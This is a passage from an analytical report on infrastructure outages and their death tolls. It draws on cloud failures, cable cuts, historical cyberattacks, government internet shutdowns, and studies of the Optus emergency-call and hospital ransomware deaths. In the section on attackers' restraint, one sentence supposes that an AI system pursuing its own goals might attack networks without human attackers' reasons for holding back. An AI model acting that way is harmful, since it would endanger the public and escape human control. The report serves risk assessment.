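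Restarted servers failed again under the waiting traffic, as in the calculation above. Microsoft also couldn't undo the change in its usual way, because the faulty code was months old and other changes had followed it. Engineers had to write a new update to restore the old behaviour. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, gives the official duration as 23 hours and 50 minutes, though email to Redmond's own organisation resumed after nearly 18 hours.

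The flood of messages that grounded American flights began on Friday 13 November. A technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, had just installed one of the two routers involved during a routine replacement of copper wire with fibre. The other had been in place in Texas for a few weeks. Older equipment on the network could not handle the traffic. *FAA leader to face Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground stop* (Funk, 2026) reports that radar and communications were intermittent at times across 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights. The fault affected both primary and backup lines, so the backup was not independent of the primary system. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for about five hours, according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026).

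L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the network, now says that two types of router were incompatible, and it has asked the manufacturer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, to change the software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise believes its device worked as the installer had configured it. Technicians had installed the same kind of device on the network at least 68 times without trouble.

On Monday 16 November, some JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble using their accounts, and United Airlines briefly delayed departures. Chase blamed an internal software bug that held up transactions with other banks, while United cited only a technology problem.

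*Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, received nearly 6 million American reports in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. But the previous 30 days had only three major outages, compared with a typical five. A single Microsoft outage accounted for about two-thirds of the week's total, with 3.9 million American reports about Microsoft services in the 60 hours after it began (Kehoe, 2026, *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*).

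Markwayne Mullin, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, suggested that AI systems which write and change code might be contributing to the outages. Experts interviewed by Walker found no sign of AI-assisted hacking but disagreed about whether AI had played a less direct part. AI can produce code faster than people can review it. It also finds security flaws quickly, which pressures organisations to patch their software in a hurry, and rushed patches break things. David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, argues that companies are dropping the tests and cross-checks that would catch such mistakes. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb replies that the outages were cascading failures of a kind engineers have seen for decades and had nothing to do with AI-written code.

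The later incident reports support Fong-Jones's account of how the failures happened. Overload spreading from server to server is an old problem, and so is new equipment that disrupts old equipment. Microsoft's incomplete load tests fit Woods's complaint, but engineers were testing on the wrong hardware long before AI wrote code. The FAA failure began with a routine installation, not an urgent patch. Chase and United have said too little to support either view. A coincidence of separate faults therefore seems the best explanation. A sustained rise in the number of major outages would be evidence that AI is making them more common, but a month with three instead of five does not show such a rise.

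### Cut cables

Damage to undersea cables has the opposite pattern. Traffic usually moves to another path within hours, but repairing the cable takes weeks.

On 6 September 2025, several cables broke in the Red Sea near Jeddah, including two that connect Europe with the Gulf and South Asia. Internet connections slowed in Pakistan, India and the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft warned of delays for Azure traffic through the Middle East and rerouted it the same day. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, thought a ship had probably dragged its anchor across the cables. Officials in Pakistan expected repairs to take four to five weeks.

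To repair an undersea cable, its owner has to locate the break, find one of the few ships equipped for the job, and get permission to work in those waters. The crew then lifts the broken ends from the seabed and splices in a new piece. Politics can slow repairs further. In February 2024, during a war, a drifting ship's anchor cut three cables off Yemen, and one of them, AAE-1, was out of service for about five months.

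Rerouting also requires spare capacity. Suppose four equal cables serve a region and each is 60% full. If one breaks, the other three can take its traffic and run at 80%. If two break, the other two would need to run at 120%, so connections slow down or fail. Something like this happened in March 2024, when four cables broke off Côte d'Ivoire, probably because of an underwater landslide. The breaks disrupted service in more than ten African countries, and operators restored much of it by buying capacity on other cables well before the repairs were complete.

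A volcanic eruption in January 2022 destroyed a long stretch of Tonga's only international cable, and the country of about 100,000 people relied on limited satellite connections for five weeks. Of the outages covered here, this one comes closest to being both severe and long. In the larger cases, either users had a substitute during a slow repair, as in the Red Sea, or they had no substitute but engineers restored the service within hours or days, as at AWS and Microsoft. For an outage to cause a catastrophe, both protections would have to fail together, across a far larger population than Tonga's.

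When a data centre is physically damaged, having a substitute again matters more than repairing it. Millward (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)*, reports that after drones hit AWS facilities in the Gulf in March, AWS urged customers to back up their data or move their work to other regions. Customers with a current copy elsewhere could move quickly, while those without one had to wait for repairs and could lose data permanently.

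### Whether concentration makes outages wider or longer

Reliance on a few providers has made some outages more widespread. Microsoft 365 has more than 450 million paid business accounts. Kehoe notes that during the November outage, Downdetector received at least 1,000 reports from each of more than 90 countries and territories. Some British hospitals rescheduled procedures, and New Zealand's immigration service paused visa processing. Reports about Gmail rose to more than 40 times their usual level, probably because people blamed Google when their emails to Microsoft users bounced.

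Even wide outages of this kind do not spread beyond the provider. Kehoe's company, Ookla, found that the time data takes to travel between users and major delivery networks did not change even at the worst point of the Microsoft failure. Macs and Linux computers kept working through CrowdStrike's faulty update.

The evidence on how long outages last is weaker. Reports about the Microsoft outage stayed at or above a fifth of their peak for about 20 hours, roughly twice as long as for any other large outage of the preceding year. Size slows some recoveries because a larger service has more users retrying and more internal dependencies to restore in the right order. But a large provider can also fix a fault once for everybody, as Cloudflare did when it replaced one file. A comparison also needs to include the failures that concentration prevents. A small company that ran its own email server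 could easily lose it for a day without any newspaper reporting it.

Rising costs do not settle the question either. Millward cites a report by Splunk, a Cisco subsidiary, that found downtime costs at the world's 2,000 largest companies had risen 50% in two years, to an average of $300 million each. Longer outages would raise these costs, but so would companies doing more of their business online.

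Even if concentration left the total amount of downtime unchanged, it would make large simultaneous failures more likely. If 1,000 hospitals each run their own computer system, and each system fails independently for one day a year, about three hospitals are affected on an average day, and a day with 20 failures would almost never happen. If all 1,000 use one provider that fails for one day a year, each hospital still loses one day, but they all lose the same day. A hospital whose systems are down can normally send patients or paperwork to a neighbour, but when the shared provider fails, the neighbour's systems are down too.

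## Deliberate attacks and government shutdowns

The failures at Rogers, AWS and Microsoft were accidents. Past attacks are closer to what an AI system might do, or help someone do, but their value as evidence depends on what the attackers wanted. If an attack was mild because the attacker had no interest in lasting damage, it is poor evidence about an attacker who wants to cause such damage.

The table covers a selection of ten well-known attacks that stopped systems from working. *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes*, by the insurance researcher Johansmeyer, counts 24 costly, widespread cyber events since 1998. The last column gives the best guess about whether the attacker wanted to cause as much disruption as possible.

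| Attack | Apparent aim | Reach | Duration | What ended it | Trying to maximise harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | A student's experiment | About 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet | A few days | University programmers shared fixes | No |
| Slammer worm, 2003 | Unknown | At least 75,000 computers | Hours, for most of the disruption | Filters, restarts and updates | No |
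| Estonia, 2007 | Political retaliation | Government, bank and news websites | Three weeks, on and off | Networks blocked foreign traffic, and the attackers stopped | No |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Black out a region | About 230,000 people | Up to six hours | Staff closed breakers by hand | Partly |
| Dyn, 2016 | Take a gaming network offline | Many large websites, mostly for American users | Several hours | Dyn filtered the traffic | No |
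| Kyiv substation, 2016 | Black out part of the city and probably damage equipment | About a fifth of Kyiv's electricity demand | About an hour | Staff restored power by hand | Probably, at that site |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Ransom | Over 200,000 computers in about 150 countries | Under a day of rapid spread, then days or weeks of repair | A researcher triggered a built-in off switch | No |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Damage Ukraine's economy | Ukraine, and foreign companies connected to it | Hours of spread, then weeks of repair | Victims rebuilt their systems | In Ukraine, largely |
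| Viasat, 2022 | Cut Ukrainian military communications | Tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe | Days to weeks | Viasat sent new modems | No |
| Kyivstar, 2023 | Destroy a mobile operator | About 24 million subscribers | One to eight days | Kyivstar rebuilt its core systems | Against that company, yes |

### Programs that spread by themselves

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone opening a file. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the first one to disrupt the internet, apparently meaning it to spread unnoticed. The program checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, in case an administrator had faked the answer. At that rate, copies piled up until the machines were too slow to use. Programmers at several universities worked out fixes within about a day, but many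 sites had disconnected by then and couldn't receive the emails explaining what to do.

Slammer spread much faster than Code Red, a large worm of 2001. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of machines infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red. At Slammer's initial pace, one infected machine would become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. The worm took about ten minutes to reach 90% of the vulnerable machines because its own traffic clogged the networks it was spreading through.

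Slammer disabled cash machines and led airlines to cancel flights. Within an hour many networks were filtering out its traffic, which relieved the congestion but came too late to prevent infections. The filtering disrupted unusually little legitimate traffic, since the worm used a type of message that few important services needed. Moore and colleagues point out that if the worm had exploited DNS, blocking its traffic could have done more harm than the worm did.

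The mild outcome therefore depended heavily on the worm's design. Slammer erased nothing and stayed in temporary memory, so restarting a computer removed it. In a statement carried by SpaceDaily, Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, said that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines. The worm could also have stopped spreading after ten minutes and lain dormant on every infected machine, and defenders had no means of preventing either outcome.

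WannaCry, which American and British officials blamed on North Korea, encrypted files and demanded payment. It exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Before doing any damage, the program tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it shut down if it got a reply. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address within hours, mainly to track infections. This stopped most of the spread, but defenders cannot count on the next worm having a similar switch.

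NotPetya looked like ransomware, but its victims had no way to recover their files by paying. Western governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence. The attackers distributed it through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread through the internal networks of companies that used the program, including foreign companies with offices in Ukraine. Maersk, the Danish shipping group, had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, which took ten days. Its chairman later said that staff working by hand had kept the fall in cargo volume to about 20%.

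Luck played a part in that recovery. Maersk's servers for managing user accounts kept copies of one another, and NotPetya erased nearly all of them. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the office before the worm arrived. Without that copy, rebuilding would have taken much longer. The attackers wanted to destroy data in Ukraine and don't seem to have cared where else NotPetya spread, but unlike Slammer, it was not built to scan the whole internet for victims.

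### Floods of traffic and the warning of 2016

A denial-of-service attack sends a target more traffic than it can handle, usually from thousands of hijacked devices. It breaks nothing, so the service returns once the traffic stops or someone filters it out. In 2007, after Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial, attackers flooded its banks, newspapers and ministries on and off for three weeks. The individual interruptions were short, though the attacks were widely called cyberwar. The attacks during Russia's war with Georgia in 2008 were short too. *Is the Fear of Cyberwar Worse Than Cyberwar Itself?* (Johansmeyer, 2023) cites an average of two and a quarter hours and a maximum of six.

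In September 2016, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2016) reported in *Someone Is Learning How to Take Down the Internet* that companies running basic internet services had described floods of traffic that seemed designed to find their breaking point. An attack would build to a certain level and stop, and the next week's would start at that level and go higher. One company had also noticed attempts to manipulate internet routes and to measure how long it took to respond. Schneier suspected a large state, probably China or Russia, and thought little could be done. Conn (2016), in *Taking Down the Internet*, passed Schneier's warning on to readers of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology.

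Five weeks later, a flood of traffic hit Dyn, a company that answered DNS queries for Twitter, Netflix, Amazon and many others. Business Insider's *This essay from last month* suggested that Schneier's "someone" seemed to have figured out how to take down the internet. Schneier (2016) disagreed the next day in *DDoS Attacks against Dyn*, guessing that China was not responsible and would not launch a pre-emptive attack on the internet. The security company Flashpoint soon noticed that the attackers had also targeted a video game company, which bzs (2016) relayed to a network operators' mailing list in *Spitballing IoT Security*. One of the attackers, a minor at the time, pleaded guilty in 2020, and American prosecutors said the group had wanted to take Sony's PlayStation gaming network offline.

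So the most famous flood of traffic in the internet's history was a side effect. That makes it weaker evidence of what a hostile state could do, but it is also slightly alarming that a few young hackers disrupted so much without aiming to. Schneier, in *Lessons From the Dyn DDoS Attack*, points out that they got the means easily, because someone had published the code for the attack about a month earlier. More than a dozen groups of hijacked devices were already using it. Once such software is published, other attackers can use it without having the skill to write it.

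Ten years after Schneier's warning, nobody has taken down the internet. Defenders have also got much better at absorbing floods of traffic. The flood that hit Dyn peaked at about 1.2 terabits per second, a record at the time. In late 2025, Cloudflare blocked a 35-second flood of 31.4 terabits per second. Schneier was too pessimistic about this type of attack. He also exaggerated when he warned of a global blackout of .com names if their registry, Verisign, went down. Resolvers store the information they get from the registry for up to two days, so most names would stop working gradually.

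The warning may still have been right about the probing. A state that maps another country's weaknesses might have no reason to use them outside a war. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese hackers had broken into communications, energy, transport and water companies, and had kept access to some for at least five years. The agencies believed the purpose was sabotage in a future conflict. If they were right, the decade was quiet both because defences were strong and because attackers chose to wait.

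### Destroying a provider's equipment

An hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, attackers got into the management network of a satellite internet service run by the American company Viasat. They sent commands that overwrote essential data on customers' modems. Ukraine's army used the service, as did households and businesses across Europe. About 5,800 German wind turbines lost remote monitoring but kept generating electricity. The satellite was unharmed and Viasat stabilised the network within days, but many modems could no longer connect. Viasat had sent distributors nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March.

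On 12 December 2023, attackers erased thousands of servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and about 24 million subscribers lost service. Illia Vitiuk, who then led cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, said the attackers had been inside the network since at least May and had destroyed the core of the company's systems. The outage disrupted air-raid alerts in some places. Calls began to return the next day, and Kyivstar had restored all services by 20 December. In the meantime, many customers bought SIM cards from competitors.

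Rogers recovered from its accident in about a day, while Kyivstar took eight days to recover fully from an attack prepared over months. Eight days is reassuringly fast for a company in a country at war. But Kyivstar's engineers still had electricity, suppliers and other phone networks, and an attacker who hit all three of Ukraine's main mobile operators at once would have removed the easiest substitute for Kyivstar's service.

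### Attacks on electricity

In December 2015, attackers cut power in western Ukraine by taking over control-room computers at three distribution companies and opening breakers remotely. They tried to slow the recovery by erasing computers, disabling equipment that linked substations to the control rooms, and flooding a customer phone line with calls. Staff restored power within six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, but the companies ran parts of their grids manually for much longer.

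A year later, attackers used a more automated program against a transmission substation near Kyiv, cutting power for about an hour. Joe Slowik, then at the security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers had intended much worse. In his reconstruction, they also tried to disable devices that protect the equipment from electrical faults, so that restoring power could cause physical damage, but mistakes in the program apparently prevented this. If he is right, the outage was short partly because the attackers tried to cause a long one and failed.

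Johansmeyer calls the 2015 attack "underwhelming" and compares it with storms. Hurricane Ida left about 430,000 households in Louisiana without power for more than a week. Even counting each household as one person, that is over 50 times as many person-hours without electricity as the attack in Ukraine could have caused. Johansmeyer uses the comparison to argue that insurers exaggerate the risk of cyberwar. It is a fair description of the past, but it is less useful for predicting what an attacker could do, because an attacker, unlike a storm, can target the equipment that is hardest to replace and attack again after it is repaired.

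The most serious recent attack on an energy system came in Poland on 29 December 2025. Attackers hacked into more than 30 wind and solar farms and a heating plant that serves almost half a million people, and tried to wipe or disable the equipment. Poland's national cybersecurity team concluded that their goal was destruction. Nobody lost electricity or heat. The wind and solar sites lost contact with the grid operator but kept producing power, and security software blocked the wiping program at the heating plant.

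Companies have had longer disruptions. An attack at the end of August 2025 stopped production at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. In September, an attack on check-in software delayed flights at Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin while airline staff checked passengers in by hand. In March 2026, an Iran-linked group claimed to have erased devices throughout the American medical equipment maker Stryker, disrupting its orders and deliveries. The drone strikes on AWS's Gulf data centres that month were also deliberate.

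### What the attackers were holding back

None of these attackers seems to have wanted to cause as much harm as possible everywhere. Criminals need victims who are able to pay. States fear retaliation, and their own economies depend on the networks they might attack. Someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible would not have these reasons for restraint, and an AI system pursuing its own goals might not either. People with that aim have mostly lacked the skill for such attacks, so the record contains almost no attempts by anyone who had both.

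The best evidence for resilience comes from cases where a capable attacker tried to do serious local damage. Russia's hackers had years of practice, a war to fight and little to lose by hurting Ukraine, yet the blackouts lasted hours and the Kyivstar outage lasted days. These cases are evidence that a skilled intruder can't easily keep a country's systems down. They are weaker evidence that a country could recover from many simultaneous attacks, because every victim had help from things that still worked, such as a competitor's network or a modem factory abroad.

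### Long outages that governments ordered

Governments have caused the longest large outages because they can keep a network off for as long as they like. Their shutdowns show how people cope without the internet for weeks or months, and no accident has cut people off for that long on the same scale.

On the evening of 27 January 2011, during mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, the Egyptian government began a five-day internet shutdown in a country with 23 million users. About 93% of Egyptian networks went offline, according to Scientific American, but the provider that served the stock exchange stayed online for several more days. Ramadan's *Isolation*, a history of the shutdown for an Egyptian rights group, reports that all three mobile companies stopped voice calls on 28 January and that some areas lost landlines for hours. Internet access returned on 2 February and text messages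 on 6 February. Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues note in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship* that the shutdown did not quell the protests and might have brought more people into the streets.

Iran shut down its internet twice in 2026. Cloudflare (2026) measured almost no traffic from the country from 8 January, during mass protests, until a lasting recovery began on 27 January. The second shutdown began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked, and lasted 87 days. A shutdown during the 2025 war with Israel lasted just under 12 days, by the Internet Society's count.

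Iran's domestic network kept running for most of the 2026 disconnection. The state had spent more than a decade building this separate system of Iranian websites and services. The National (2026) reports that banking and deliveries continued on it, and Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026) found little disruption to domestic services in the first days of the war. But from 13 March, Filterwatch (2026) reported that disruptions had reached government platforms and the banking system. The authorities gave selected officials, newsrooms and businesses access to the global internet.

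The January shutdown was a harder but shorter test. Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026) describes how the authorities cut the domestic network, mobile phones and even landlines along with the internet. Text messages returned after about a week, and domestic services such as the ride-hailing company Snapp returned after about nine days. The domestic network may not have been cut completely, since the report also describes a messaging app that used Iranian infrastructure throughout the blackout and reached at least hundreds of thousands of people. Filterwatch attributes the government's retreat from a total blackout largely to the economic cost.

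Iran's routers kept announcing most of their IPv4 addresses in both shutdowns, so the government was mostly filtering traffic on an intact network. It could restore access by changing the filters, and traffic rose about fifteenfold on the first day. Repair would take much longer if an attacker erased the routers' settings. Mohammad Hafez Hakami, Iran's deputy communications minister, has since warned that if Starlink satellite terminals became common, the state would have to cut electricity to cut the internet (quoted in Digital Impact Lab, 2026, *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*). Cutting electricity would also stop the domestic services that made the long shutdown bearable.

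Tigray, a region of about six million people in northern Ethiopia, had the longest shutdown of the three. The Internet Society puts it at 818 days from November 2020, when civil war began. Phones worked again in some areas for a few months in early 2021, then stopped working until December 2022. The World Health Organization had to send reports on paper, by hand. Much of the region had no electricity for long periods, and the government restricted deliveries of food and medicine. PBS reports that the banks were also closed. People had almost nothing to fall back on, and at least tens of thousands died.

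### Why nobody can isolate the deaths

Governments order long shutdowns during wars and uprisings, when many people die for other reasons. An official inquiry found that at least 846 people died in Egypt's uprising, and CBS News' *Egyptian revolution cost at least 846 lives* describes how police shot protesters in the head and chest. Ramadan believes that many victims died because nobody could call an ambulance. This is plausible for some of them, but counting those deaths would require knowing whether a working phone would have brought each person help in time.

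Cutting communications may also let security forces kill with fewer witnesses, and it hides the evidence afterwards. Thousands of people died in Iran's January crackdown, according to the Associated Press's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) explains that many events were hard to verify because information could not leave the country. Such deaths are a consequence of disconnection, but they also require a government that wants to kill people, so an outage in a peaceful country would not cause them.

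Tigray has the best data on causes of death. McGowan, Cassidy-Seyoum and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-attributable mortality in Tigray Region, Ethiopia*, asked 791 Tigrayans living abroad what had happened to their relatives. Of 310 reported deaths inside Tigray from the start of the war to the end of the survey, 72% were from intentional injuries and 21% from starvation or disease. They estimate that the conflict killed more than 102,000 people aged 15 and over. If the survey's proportions held for that total, starvation and disease would account for about 21,000 of those deaths.

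Lost communications could explain only part of that number. A review of the medical evidence, *Perilous medicine in Tigray*, describes the loss of telecommunications alongside blockades of fuel, cash, food and medicines. *Vicarious trauma on the hemodialysis healthcare workers*, a paper on kidney patients under the siege, reports that more than 70% of health facilities had been vandalised or looted. Working phones would not have brought in the dialysis supplies that the government was keeping out. The 21,000 isn't a firm upper limit either, because some of the wounded might have lived if someone could have called for help, and the survey recorded few deaths of children.

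A small rise in deaths during Iran's shutdown could have gone unnoticed. A population of 90 million with a death rate of about five per thousand a year would normally have around 107,000 deaths in 87 days. If losing the global internet had raised that by 1%, the extra 1,100 deaths would be impossible to pick out in a country at war. If it had doubled the rate, hospitals and cemeteries would have been overwhelmed, and Iranians would probably have said so once they were back online. The shutdown is therefore decent evidence that a country can lose the global internet for three months without mass death, as long as its power, banks and domestic networks mostly keep working.

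## Counting the deaths

Even a thousand extra deaths from the outage in Iran would have been hard to detect, because a war was killing people at the same time. Peaceful countries keep better records, but they can also miss a small number of deaths. The claim that outages have killed few people therefore depends on how people count the deaths.

### Two ways to count

Attributed deaths are those that an inquiry, coroner or hospital links to a particular event. A death is counted only if somebody suspects a connection, investigates it and publishes the result. If a man dies of a heart attack because he couldn't call an ambulance, his death certificate will normally record only the heart attack. Organisations may also prefer not to investigate, and Michigan Public (2023) reports that hospitals and other victims of major ransomware attacks are extremely hesitant to come forward. This method can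 also overcount, since some people whose calls fail would have died even if an ambulance had come.

Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected for a given place and time. Statisticians estimate the expected number from previous years and subtract it from the actual number. Nobody has to know why any particular person died, so this method includes deaths that coroners miss. But it also includes deaths from anything else unusual, such as a heatwave, and it can't detect a toll smaller than normal day-to-day variation.

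About 900 people die in Canada on an average day. If the deaths are independent of one another, the standard deviation of the daily count is the square root of 900, or 30, and about 95% of days will have between 840 and 960 deaths. A one-day outage that killed fewer than about 60 people would therefore not show up in the count. The Rogers outage of July 2022 could have killed 50 Canadians without a noticeable change in the national figures, though 500 deaths would have been obvious. In practice the threshold is somewhat higher than 60, because weather and infections also change the count.

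Longer outages are easier to detect. Over *T* days, Canada would normally have 900*T* deaths, and the detection threshold would be 60√*T* extra deaths. A 25-day outage would need to kill about 300 people to be detectable, or only 12 a day. Researchers can also study a smaller group that an outage is likely to harm, such as hospital patients, so that deaths among everyone else don't hide the effect.

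### The Optus failure of September 2025

The clearest case of deaths attributed to an outage comes from Australia, where telecoms companies must check on people whose emergency calls failed during a significant outage, instead of waiting for a family or a doctor to report a problem. ACMA, the country's communications regulator, enforces this rule.

On 18 September 2025, during a firewall upgrade, Optus and its contractor Nokia closed a gateway at an exchange in South Australia without first diverting the calls that passed through it. Ordinary calls took another route, but calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number, failed (RNZ, 2025). The fault affected South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and the far west of New South Wales.

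Optus commissioned Kerry Schott, an experienced executive, to review the failure. As James reports in *Early warnings not heeded in deadly triple-zero outage*, Schott found that 455 of 605 emergency calls failed to connect over almost 14 hours. Five people told an Optus call centre that they couldn't get through, but staff did not pass on their warnings. Engineers also received early alerts but assumed the upgrade was causing them. The companies took 13 hours to understand the problem, then fixed it within minutes.

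A phone is supposed to switch to another company's network if its own can't carry an emergency call. Only 66 callers got through this way. Some phones needed 40 to 60 seconds to switch, and Schott thought people were unlikely to wait that long while hearing nothing.

The official numbers kept changing. In *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, Chisholm, a senior official in the communications department, recalls that Optus first told the government about up to ten affected calls. Chisholm gave senators a figure of more than 600 calls and three deaths. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports an initial count of four deaths, which Optus cut to two after hearing from police. One early case was an eight-week-old baby near Adelaide, but according to WSWS (2025), a socialist news site, police later thought the outage was "unlikely" to have contributed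 to the baby's death.

Even the figure of two is provisional. The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends* reports that coroners were still investigating a year after the outage. A similar dispute followed an outage at Telstra, Australia's largest telecoms company, on 8 July 2026. That outage affected more than 600 emergency calls, according to Telecompaper's *Telstra faces multiple investigations after nationwide outage*. After a person died in South Australia, Telstra said it had no active outage in that area, according to SBS News' *Telstra says no 'active outage' in area where person died* (2026).

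### A day without emergency calls

Two deaths in 455 failed calls is a rate of 0.44%, or about one death for every 228 calls. With so few deaths, chance alone makes the rate very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 1.6%. There would be about a one in forty chance of seeing two or more deaths if the true rate were 0.05%, and the same chance of seeing two or fewer if it were 1.6%.

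The National Emergency Number Association estimates that people in the United States make about 240 million emergency calls a year, or roughly 658,000 a day. If every call failed for one day and the Optus rate applied, about 2,900 people would die. The 95% range runs from about 350 deaths to more than 10,000.

This calculation is rough, and the central figure is probably too high. The Optus failure became well known because people died, so its death rate is likely to be higher than in a typical outage. About 2,700 emergency calls failed in the earlier Optus outage of November 2023 (Davis, 2024, *Senate report into Optus outage recommends greater accountability*), and no inquiry seems to have linked a death to that outage. Combining the two outages gives a death rate of 0.06% and about 420 American deaths. But Optus failed to make 369 of the required welfare checks in 2023, so it could have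 missed some deaths.

A medical comparison also points to a lower figure. Cardiac arrest is the emergency in which minutes matter most. The American Heart Association's figures imply that nearly 1,000 Americans a day have one outside hospital, and that about nine in ten die even with an ambulance service. If all the survivors had died because no ambulance came, there would have been only about 100 more deaths. Strokes, injuries, overdoses and difficult births would add more, but it is hard to see how they would bring the total to 2,900.

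The number of failed calls is uncertain too. ACMA (2026) is suing Optus over 1,005 alleged breaches of two legal duties, without explaining how these relate to the 455 calls. If 1,005 separate calls had failed, the death rate per failed call would be less than half as high. Emergency calls also differ between countries, and many American ones are accidental, repeated or about minor problems.

During the Optus outage, some Australians got through on another network, and others could borrow a phone that worked. Neither would help Americans if every emergency line failed, so an American failure would be worse in that respect. But everyone would soon know about a national failure and could drive to a hospital or a fire station, whereas the Optus callers had no warning.

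The death toll seems most likely to be in the hundreds, but it could reach a few thousand. That would be a major disaster, but far from a global catastrophe. Even at 2,900 deaths a day, an outage of emergency calls would have to last 32 years to kill a tenth of Americans. A catastrophic toll would require losing something that far more people need every day, such as water or food.

### Patients in hospital during a ransomware attack

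Doctors can rarely tell whether a missing computer record killed a particular patient. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) studies the question statistically, across many ransomware attacks on American hospitals. It links a database of attacks from 2016 to 2021 to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers Americans aged 65 and over. An earlier draft with the same title (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) counts 74 attacks affecting 163 hospitals.

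Hospitals under attack turn ambulances away and cancel operations, so the patients who arrive then may be healthier or sicker than usual, and comparing them with earlier patients would be misleading. The researchers therefore concentrated on patients who were already in hospital when staff discovered the attack. Neprash told the health policy podcast Tradeoffs (2023) that the timing of attacks is close to random, so hospitals can't prepare by changing which patients they admit. The researchers tested this and found no hospital characteristic that predicted the week of an attack.

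Patients who are still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have already gone home, with or without an attack. To allow for this, the researchers used a difference-in-differences design:

1. At the attacked hospitals, compare the death rate of patients who were there when the attack began with the rate of patients who arrived in the previous five weeks but left before it.
2. Make the same comparison, for the same dates, at hospitals that were not under attack.
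3. Subtract the second gap from the first.

The result is the effect of the attack if the two gaps would have been equal without it. The researchers also adjusted for age, chronic illness, intensive care and other differences between patients.

They used two control groups. The main one is similar hospitals in the same state but in a different referral region, which excludes neighbouring hospitals that took in diverted patients. The other is hospitals that criminals attacked at least five weeks later.

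| Control group | Average in-hospital death rate | Extra deaths per 100 patients | 95% range for extra deaths | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar hospitals elsewhere in the state | 3.74% | 1.27 | 0.4 to 2.1 | 34% |
| Hospitals attacked later | 3.64% | 1.40 | 0.5 to 2.3 | 38% |

The rise is large even without the two biggest attacks. When Neprash and colleagues left them out, the extra deaths fell only slightly, to 1.15 and 1.26 per 100 patients. In the earlier draft, the effect was bigger in the 31 attacks where news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care, as one would expect if the disruption caused the deaths.

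The percentages, though, compare the extra deaths with the average death rate for all patients in the sample, and patients who were still in hospital on the chosen date died more often even where there was no attack. Before adjustment for the type of admission, their death rate was two to three percentage points higher. Measured against their own normal risk, the rise would be roughly a fifth to a quarter, but the number of extra deaths would be the same.

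A more serious doubt is that the earlier draft by McGlave and colleagues found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days. Without working records and scanners, hospitals might have kept dying patients longer, so that some died there instead of at home or in a hospice. That would raise deaths in hospital without raising the total. Chance could also explain the difference, because more patients die within 30 days than in hospital, which makes one extra death per hundred patients harder to detect. The draft's main estimate was also weaker, at 21%, with a control group that included all eligible hospitals elsewhere in the state. The later results are more convincing, but they don't remove the doubt about the 30-day figures.

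The cybersecurity news site SecureWorld (2024) reports the research team's estimate at that stage, which was that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The larger effects in the published paper would imply around 70 to 80 deaths if the number of exposed patients were the same. Both figures leave out younger patients and people with private Medicare plans. They also assume that the attacks caused additional deaths and did not just change where people died.

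Even 67 deaths over 74 attacks is less than one per attack. A hospital would have no reason to notice one extra death among its elderly patients, and a coroner would have no reason to investigate it. The deaths became visible only when researchers combined dozens of attacks, which they could do partly because they had collected their own data. SC Magazine's *Healthcare disruptions rise due to ransomware attacks though reporting gaps limit insights* covers an earlier study in which one in five attacks on healthcare providers was missing from the federal database.

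Patient numbers at the attacked hospitals fell by 17 to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the published abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Nearby hospitals treated most of the patients who went elsewhere. Neprash and colleagues found no clear rise in deaths among patients already in the attacked hospitals, although their estimates are too imprecise to exclude a small one. Michigan Public reports that a University of California San Diego team found longer waits and many more suspected strokes in emergency departments next to a hospital attacked in 2021.

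### CrowdStrike and WannaCry

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 hit many more hospitals at once. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, researchers at the University of California San Diego used internet scans to see which hospital services had stopped responding. They found disruption at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals they could observe, or 34%. They classed 239 of the 1,098 failed services as directly patient-facing, a category that includes health records, medical images and fetal monitoring. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not confirmed that the affected networks used its software.

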